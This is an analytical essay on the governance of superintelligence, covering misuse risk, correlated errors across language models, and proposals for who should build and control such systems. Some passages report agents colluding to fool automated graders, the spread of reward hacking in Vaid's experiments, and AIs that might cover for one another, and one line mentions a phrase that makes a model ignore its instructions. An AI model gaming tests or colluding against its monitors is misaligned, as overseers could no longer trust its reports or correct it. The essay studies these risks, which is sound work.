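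Wide access helps defenders too. If each of n users has a chance p of attempting an attack in a given year, and defences stop a share d of all attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n. A billion users with p at one in a million would attempt about 1,000 attacks a year. To keep the yearly chance of a success below 1 per cent, defences would have to stop all but about one attack in 100,000. Defences that stopped 99 per cent would let about ten through each year.

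The argument about misuse depends on the worst weapon that a user could make cheaply. Ten successful attacks a year would be bearable if each one emptied some bank accounts, but not if each released a disease that could kill a billion people.

In the interview *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) bases his argument mostly on software. He thinks AI is more like the printing press or the internet than nuclear weapons, and that spreading it widely is the best way to let people secure their own systems. He expects break-ins to get worse at first, because attackers adapt quickly, but defence to win in the long run. He notes that many of today's attackers trick closed commercial models into helping them, so banning open models would not stop them. Naam, whose family left a dictatorship in Egypt when he was three, also distrusts rulers who call a technology too dangerous for ordinary people. In 1501, for example,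 Pope Alexander VI demanded full control of the printing presses because they could spread evils as well as useful books.

Software is the easiest case for defenders. One company can write a fix and send it to every computer within days, and a developer can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Human bodies take much longer to protect. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and most of the world waited longer. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and nurses would have to give them.

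Some future weapons may have no adequate defence. Biologists worry, for example, about "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Defenders would have to counter every cheap weapon a superintelligence could design, while an attacker would need only one that worked. Threats of retaliation deter a few governments with much to lose, but would not deter everyone in a very large group. Governments can restrict ingredients such as enriched uranium, but that helps only with weapons that need something scarce. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

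Naam replies that the proposed controls invite totalitarian rule. This objection is serious because an authority that wanted to stop everyone else from running a superintelligence would have to watch chips and laboratories all over the world, including smaller and smaller ones as training got cheaper. He says he would change his mind if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, but that condition leaves out the more common fear that a person will use a model to make something terrible.

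Naam's case is fairly strong for hacking, provided that defenders get new systems first. For engineered diseases, the arithmetic implies that very few holders would be safer unless defences become almost perfect, and nobody has shown how they could.

### One flaw in every copy

A single system would reduce the number of people who could misuse it, but everyone who relied on it would share its faults. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models already underpin services in health care, finance and education, so one vulnerability can cause failures in several of them at once. An attacker who found a phrase that made the model ignore its instructions could use it against both hospitals and banks. But the owner of a hosted model could repair it for everyone at once, which is harder when thousands of organisations run their own copies.

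Using several models adds protection only if they fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved.

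Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked them at random. Although the firms chose their models separately, an applicant whom one model ranked low had a good chance of being ranked low by the others.

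Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8 per cent of questions, independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64 per cent, but these models would both be wrong on about 5 per cent, so when one is wrong, the other usually is too.

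A standard formula turns the correlation ρ into the number of independent judges that n judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three frontier models this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 effectively independent judges. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Mixing strong models with weaker open-weight ones raised the number of effectively independent judges, but the three frontier models still gave more accurate majority verdicts than the mixture.

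An average correlation can also hide the worst case, in which every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the rate that Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. But no vote among these models could have solved those problems, because none of the models had the right answer.

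A majority vote among models can be wrong even when one of them has the right answer. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

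Some of this agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem connected even if they are not. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among frontier models barely changed on one set of questions and fell slightly on another, so difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the agreement. They did not establish the cause, but the large developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on one another's outputs.

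People who consult several models still get some protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut failures by two thirds. In another experiment, combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. Models' errors are more correlated than those of human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

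All these studies count wrong answers, but an AI with dangerous goals might still answer correctly. Nobody has measured whether AIs from rival developers would have the same dangerous goals. The developers use similar methods, so if one makes a training mistake without noticing, the others could easily make it too.

### AIs that check or corrupt each other

Naam would like everyone in the AI community to use their systems to check one another's. Companies have a commercial reason to find faults in a rival's product, and a rival's AI is less likely than a company's own to be secretly loyal to that company's chief executive. If each checker misses one in ten dangerous plans, three checkers that fail independently would all miss only one in a thousand, but three that always fail on the same plans would still miss one in ten.

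Checkers can also come from the group they are supposed to check. In the incident that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They divided the work of finding ways to fool the automated grader, and some accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group. METR's three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because reading the records by hand would have taken far too long. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

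In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how cheating starts and spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong. The instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer the faulty test expected.

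Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 34 per cent cheated as well, although nearly every cheat they saw was labelled "rejected". They may have used the record as a source of methods and ignored the verdicts.

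Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. In the first round after that agent cheated, 11 per cent of the others cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. In these networks the cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

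Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 when one teammate warned them, and 2 when two teammates did. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. So if a checker approves even one bad action, several honest colleagues may not be able to undo the harm.

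Every agent in the large networks was a copy of one OpenAI model, so the results apply more to a swarm with a single owner than to rival systems. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A mixture of models might therefore stop a cheat that spreads easily among copies of one model. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's developer is a poor guide to whether it would resist. All the tasks were programming problems, and agents might respond differently to a teammate that broke the law.

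Vaid's agents copied what they saw, without any plan to deceive people. More capable systems could collude deliberately. If two rival AIs each wanted something people would forbid, each might do better by keeping quiet about the other than by reporting it. Their owners could encourage reporting, for example by rewarding each AI for faults it proved in the other, but the owners would have to be able to judge the proof.

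### Whether many AIs already form a superintelligence

An essay from RAND claims that a "distributed superintelligence is already here" because AI models and agents are multiplying and coordinating, and together can do things that no single model can. The essay attributes much of AI's power to properties of machines, such as speed, large memories and easy copying, that amplify fairly ordinary intelligence.

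A group that can do what none of its members can is not necessarily superintelligent. If that were enough, an aircraft manufacturer and its suppliers would count, because together they build hundreds of airliners a year and no single person knows how to build one. The Manhattan Project would count too. The AI systems of 2026 do not far exceed the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, separately or together, and most of them work for different customers on unrelated tasks.

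*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), from researchers at Google, presents the same idea as a forecast. It argues that general AI might emerge from groups of weaker agents, much as people form organisations. Developers who test one model at a time before release could then miss the group's abilities. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI are a small example, because they divided labour and did something nobody had asked them to do. But they were good only at hacking, and they ran inside one company's systems.

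RAND urges governments to look beyond the few leading laboratories to the open-weight models and agents already in use. This advice doesn't depend on RAND's definition. It would matter even if one company alone had a superintelligence, because millions of weaker systems would still be running outside its control.

### Competition and the case for a singleton

Rival owners may take risks that a sole owner would not. Suppose two companies are preparing to sell a new AI in a market worth $100 billion, and each can test it fully or skip the tests. If they make the same choice, they split the market. If only one skips the tests, it launches first and takes $80 billion. Each company that skips also creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost both companies $100 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion each. The first company's expected profit, in billions of dollars, is then:

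| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 | 10 |
| Company skips tests | 70 | 30 |

Suppose two competing companies each decide whether to test a product before releasing it. Each earns $20 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $30 billion each, when they could have earned $50 billion each by testing. Basu uses this kind of problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma, to explain why AI developers may keep racing even though many of their leaders want to slow down. A company that owned both products would test them, since it would gain nothing by rushing one out ahead of the other. It might still take risks that would harm only other people.

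Competition could also speed up the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario in which companies replace their managers with AI one after another, because the automated firms outcompete the rest. The automated firms come to trade mainly with each other and eventually use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

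A hypothetical example shows how strong this pressure could be. Two groups of AI-run firms each start with half of the economy. One reinvests its whole surplus and doubles in size every year. The other spends half of its surplus on people and grows by 50 per cent a year. After ten years the first group is about 18 times as large as the second, whose share of the economy has fallen to about 5 per cent. The blogger Beren adds that the AIs' values might drift as they learn from one another. Even random drift would be dangerous, because almost every change would take those values further from what people want.

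A law that made every firm spend the same share on people would remove the disadvantage, but only if some authority could enforce it on everyone. Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could enforce such rules. It could stop arms races and keep evolution from favouring agents that cared only about growth. It could also prevent a race to colonise space in which competitors burned up resources that everyone might have shared. If people set up a singleton in advance, it might stop a small elite from using a sudden breakthrough to take nearly everything.

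Rivals can sometimes solve such problems without a single authority. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) sees parallels between AI racing and nuclear arms control, where countries slowed down by sharing information and checking one another's claims. That works best with few rivals, because two governments can inspect each other far more easily than a thousand companies can.

The main weakness of a singleton is that its makers get only one attempt. Beren points out that people have almost never solved a hard technical problem without trial and error. Alignment researchers in 2015 could not have made a model like GPT-4 behave well on the first try, because hardly anyone foresaw what such models would be like. With many AIs of roughly equal power, people could learn from a bad one and build a better one next. Beren thinks such a world could survive a rogue AI, as societies survive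 criminals, so long as well-behaved AIs are numerous and attack is not much easier than defence.

Suppose each superintelligence has a one in five chance of turning out badly. If one system rules the world, the whole world has the same chance of going badly. If ten independent systems share it, the chance that all ten turn out badly is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. Ten systems are much safer than one if the good ones can contain a bad one, but much more dangerous if a single bad one can destroy the rest. Real systems would also not be fully independent. If all ten inherited the same flaw from the same training method, they would fail together one time in five, and the world would be no safer than with a single system.

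Bostrom fears that because a singleton has no neighbours, a whole civilisation could go wrong at once. In a divided world, a badly governed state may lose ground to its neighbours, learn from them, or see its people leave. About three million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall closed the border in 1961. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere else to go, and better surveillance might prevent any challenge from inside, so its rule could be permanent.

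Some people expect a ruler with a loyal superintelligence to be kinder than past dictators, who were often badly informed and afraid of rivals. Making everybody rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing. Most people may well be kinder in that position, but some might not be. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, as Bostrom suggests, so that people could compare them and move between them, but a bad singleton would have strong reasons not to allow this.

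## Proposals for who should hold superintelligence and who should have access

Some people want to spread superintelligence as widely as possible, some want a few trusted holders, and some want nobody to build it. Six proposals cover most of this range:

| Proposal | Who builds | Who controls | Who may use | How much use is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal superintelligence | Several companies, and anyone able to build on open models | Each user directs an agent, but companies own most of the chips | Everyone | A free allowance, then as much as people can pay for |
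| Coalition of democracies | Companies in member countries | Those companies, under government rules | Mainly members | High for members, limited by scarce chips for others |
| One international project | One joint organisation | Member governments | Whoever the members approve | As much as one project's chips allow |
| Worldwide shareholding | One company or several | Managers, holders of voting shares and the host government | Customers | As much as customers buy |
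| Non-proliferation | A few approved states | Those states | Others, under supervision | As much as the approved states supply |
| Ban | Nobody | An international authority polices the ban | Everyone keeps weaker AI | No use of superintelligence |

How well each could work depends largely on how long the leader stays ahead and how easily others can copy it.

### A superintelligence for each person

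Mark Zuckerberg described the widest of these plans in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Every person would have an agent that worked for them around the clock. Billions of people would use a free version, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in a continuous auction. Meta also plans to resume releasing some models openly, and promises a private mode in which even the company can't see what people tell their agents.

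Zuckerberg thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He would rather have many agents with different goals check one another, as competing businesses do. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but he expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. The example leaves out computing power. A litigant who could pay for ten thousand copies of the lawyer would still have an advantage over one who relied on the free version.

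To limit misuse, Zuckerberg would give governments unfinished versions of new models so that they could fix important systems before public release. He would control dangerous materials rather than knowledge, and would change this approach if people began using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Waiting for misuse before changing the approach is reasonable for small harms, but the first engineered pandemic might be a catastrophe.

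The plan assumes that no developer gets far ahead. Zuckerberg raises the most serious difficulty himself. Once AI can improve itself, a developer that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, and he thinks a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If such a system ran on 5 of every 100 units of the world's computing power and nobody else had its methods, its 5 units would be equivalent to 500. Everyone else would have 95, so the system would have 84 per cent of the world's effective computing power.

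Zuckerberg answers that several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time. He also wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power to keep up while reserving most of it for the public. In the example, reserving 95 per cent for the public isn't enough unless the public's agents also get the better methods. If they did, the self-improving system's share would fall back to 5 per cent. The plan therefore depends on developers quickly sharing the methods they have most reason to keep secret.

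Meta would also remain in control of its own models. Zuckerberg has given the company's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and check each release against them. As the controlling shareholder, he could probably replace directors who displeased him.

Konwinski wants to widen access through a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, with enough chips and staff for academics to work on the strongest models. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to methods the companies overlook. The commons would increase the number of people who can build AI, while Meta's free agents would mainly increase the number who use it.

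### Sharing among democracies

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a coalition of friendly countries that would share the technology and keep it from hostile ones. Members would trade chips and chip-making machines freely with each other, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and agree on safety rules. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen fighting Second World War marines.

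In each member country, independent testers would examine the strongest models, and the government could block the dangerous ones, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Amodei would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action a right to advice from AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies first admit independent evaluators, then agree with other companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress. He also proposed that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express, he would start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years to make room for these negotiations.

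The proposal depends on chips remaining hard to get. Chhabra (2025), who represented Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class staff and stay close behind partly by exploiting loopholes in export controls.

If the coalition slowed down alone, it could gain no more extra time than the length of its lead before rivals caught up. Suppose its developers are nine months ahead and start working at half speed while their rivals continue at full speed. The rivals catch up after 18 months, by which time the leaders have done nine months' work, so they have gained nine extra months for safety research. If the leaders work at a quarter of full speed instead, the rivals catch up after 12 months and the gain is still nine months.

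Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but by his own estimate American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei's best reply is that tighter chip controls would lengthen the lead. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had less American work to copy.

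The same controls may make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry rejected the September plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state newspaper China Daily compared it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Tom's Hardware). But the newspaper also called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone, so an agreement may still be possible.

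Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expressed support for the September plan. President Trump refused a slowdown. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own conduct also counts against the plan, because its effort to stay ahead prompts its competitors to race.

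### One project run by many governments

Governments could instead pool their money, chips and researchers in one project, and vote on what it builds and who may use it. One model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where each of about two dozen member states has one vote. Another is Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with 61 per cent of the votes. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have explored a version of the Intelsat model for AI.

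If the United States and China both joined, the project would end the main race. It would work only if the members together were far ahead of everyone else or could stop outsiders from catching up. It would also need far more money than earlier scientific collaborations. CERN spends about $1.5 billion a year, an amount Anthropic now spends on computing power and infrastructure in about two weeks.

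Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that those who now hold power would accept a project run by the United Nations. International bodies are often slow, and none runs a frontier AI project. Intelsat, the international satellite organization, partly answers these doubts, since its voting rules gave the United States a reason to join and its first satellite was in orbit within a year of its founding. But the United States already had the satellites and rockets, whereas an AI project would have to persuade companies worth trillions of dollars to hand over their work.

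### Shares in the developer

Bostrom himself proposes leaving development to companies and letting the whole world invest in them. He calls this Open Global Investment and describes it as "basically the status quo", with improvements. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments would buy shares in the developer, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government, probably the American one, would set safety rules and promise not to nationalise the developer or tax it punitively. The developer would put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host government broke its promises.

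Bostrom expects shareholders to defend the company's property rights because their investments depend on those rights. A rival government that could buy part of the winning company might also be less desperate to win. He leaves open whether there should be one developer or several. If there were one, friendly governments could help it build a long lead, for example by limiting competitors' access to chips.

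The shares need not all carry the same voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, one class has 1 vote per share, another has 10 and a third has 1,000. If a company issued a billion shares of the first class, 100 million of the second and a million of the third, each class would have a billion votes. Holders of the third class would own less than 0.1 per cent of the company but have a third of the votes. He would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread.

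The obvious objection is that most people own few or no shares. Bostrom compares the plan with a project owned by the US government. If all Americans, 4.2 per cent of humanity, had equal stakes and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042), on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is only slightly more equal, although taxes on the profits would spread them further. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for people too poor to invest.

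Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 was an imperfect test of the idea. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) names state investors from Abu Dhabi and Qatar among the company's backers, and The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* reports that Singapore's state fund owns about 1 per cent. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Foreign investors can therefore share in the company's profits but can't outvote the people who run it.

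A government also cannot easily bind its successors. A new president might nationalise the company anyway, or control it without owning it. The order of June 2026 determined who could use Anthropic's models but did not change who owned the company.

### Limiting or banning construction

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers. Other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine countries have them now. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, also want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and developers to guard their models' weights from theft.

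Such a system works only while builders need something scarce that inspectors can find, as they now need chips. But if better algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months, a training run that takes 100,000 chips now will take about 1,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to find sites a hundredth of the size. They could lower the legal limit each year, but they would eventually have to inspect hospitals and film studios too.

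Non-proliferation also allows some states to build a technology and forbids the rest. India never joined the nuclear treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and built its own bomb. Countries without a superintelligence might give up even more, because they would depend on the approved states for much of their economy as well as their defence. Supporters could offer them cheap, supervised access, as the treaty offered civil nuclear power, but the approved states could later withdraw it.

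A ban on dangerous AI development would apply to everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt such development. The agreement would limit the computing operations in a training run, track chips to check compliance, and restrict some research, because better algorithms would otherwise let a developer do more with a permitted run. People could keep using existing AI.

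*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would assume that any developer that broke the treaty's limits without authorisation intended to build superintelligence, and would not have to prove it.

Support for a ban goes beyond these groups. In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, because it could let authoritarian states build AI first and would delay great benefits. Lifland replies that the United States should pause immediately, to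 gain time and show China that it is serious, and resume slowly only if China insists on racing. Resuming would limit the loss if talks failed, but six months of failed talks would still use up half or more of a lead of six to twelve months.

Any agreement would also need inspections that both sides trusted. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. In 1988, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals, their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Forbidden training runs may be harder to detect, though, because they could look like ordinary customer traffic, while an underground explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres.

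### Sharing the money but not the decisions

Under any plan that permits superintelligence, its owner could share the gains and still make every decision. One way to share them is a windfall clause, in which a developer commits in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits. The commitment costs almost nothing while such profits are very unlikely, so a company may agree to it early.

Suppose a developer earns a profit of $1 trillion a year and a windfall clause commits it to paying out 10 per cent worldwide. Split among 8.2 billion people, that $100 billion comes to about $12 each a year. Each recipient would get $125 if the money went only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, and nearly $300 if it went only to Americans. To pay everyone on Earth $1,000 a year at the same rate, developers would need combined annual profits of $82 trillion, about two thirds of current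 world output. A windfall clause could therefore replace wages only if AI had already transformed the economy or the percentage were much higher.

Companies can also change their promises before the profits arrive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit instead received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, which may prove valuable.

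Public equity gives a government or a public fund shares in the developer. A 10 per cent stake would bring in the same $100 billion a year if the company paid out all its profit. If investors valued the company at twenty times its profit, the stake would be worth $2 trillion, or about $240 for each person on Earth. The shares could come with or without votes. Alaska uses a similar approach for oil, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state fund.

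Countries that invested early have already gained much more than $12 a head. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading, according to The National. That is roughly $1,800 for every resident of the United Arab Emirates, though the residents have no direct claim on it. Public equity can spread wealth unevenly between countries, because only governments with money to invest can buy a stake.

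Governments can tax companies without relying on their goodwill. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, Amodei would consider a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people assets of their own. But US taxes would mostly benefit Americans. Countries without a developer could tax AI sales within their borders, but they would risk a dispute with the developer's government or the loss of the service.

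A compute allotment gives people a share of the AI's working time. Altman suggested something like this in 2024 as an alternative to cash payments. If a company running ten million copies of its AI set aside a tenth of them for the public, each person on Earth would get about 74 seconds of a copy's time a week. People could pool their seconds to run a medical project, or sell them to a business and keep the money. In Meta's auction, by contrast, people who can't match the highest bids get only the free version.

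These payments give recipients no say in what the AI does unless public shares carry enough votes. People who depended on the payments for their living would also need a government strong enough to make the owner keep paying.

### Laws, talks and company promises in late 2026

By December 2026, chip controls had more legal force than any other part of these proposals. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, with some exceptions. In June, Amodei urged Congress to go further and endorsed two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. Anthropic has had a stricter rule of its own since September 2025. It refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world if their majority owners are based in China or another restricted region, a policy Chhabra described to the Senate.

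In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the US government to build the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg warned that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. The positions are compatible, since the employees asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, but they suggest that Zuckerberg and Zhao weigh the risks differently.

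At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It covers how companies supervise their systems, through internal controls, audits and board oversight, but does not settle who may own a superintelligence.

The United States and China also planned a dialogue on AI in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American delegation. The Center for American Progress advised beforehand against expecting a treaty, but wanted the two governments to discuss loss of control and the pace of development. By November, Amodei was praising the White House for steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline might prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what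 either side builds. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use their talks to prepare verification measures, which both a speed limit and a ban would need.

Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit some too. Both companies kept the right to build a superintelligence and to choose its customers. They could also withdraw the evaluators' access, unless Congress passes a law like the one Amodei has outlined, which would require frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators and meet four other requirements.
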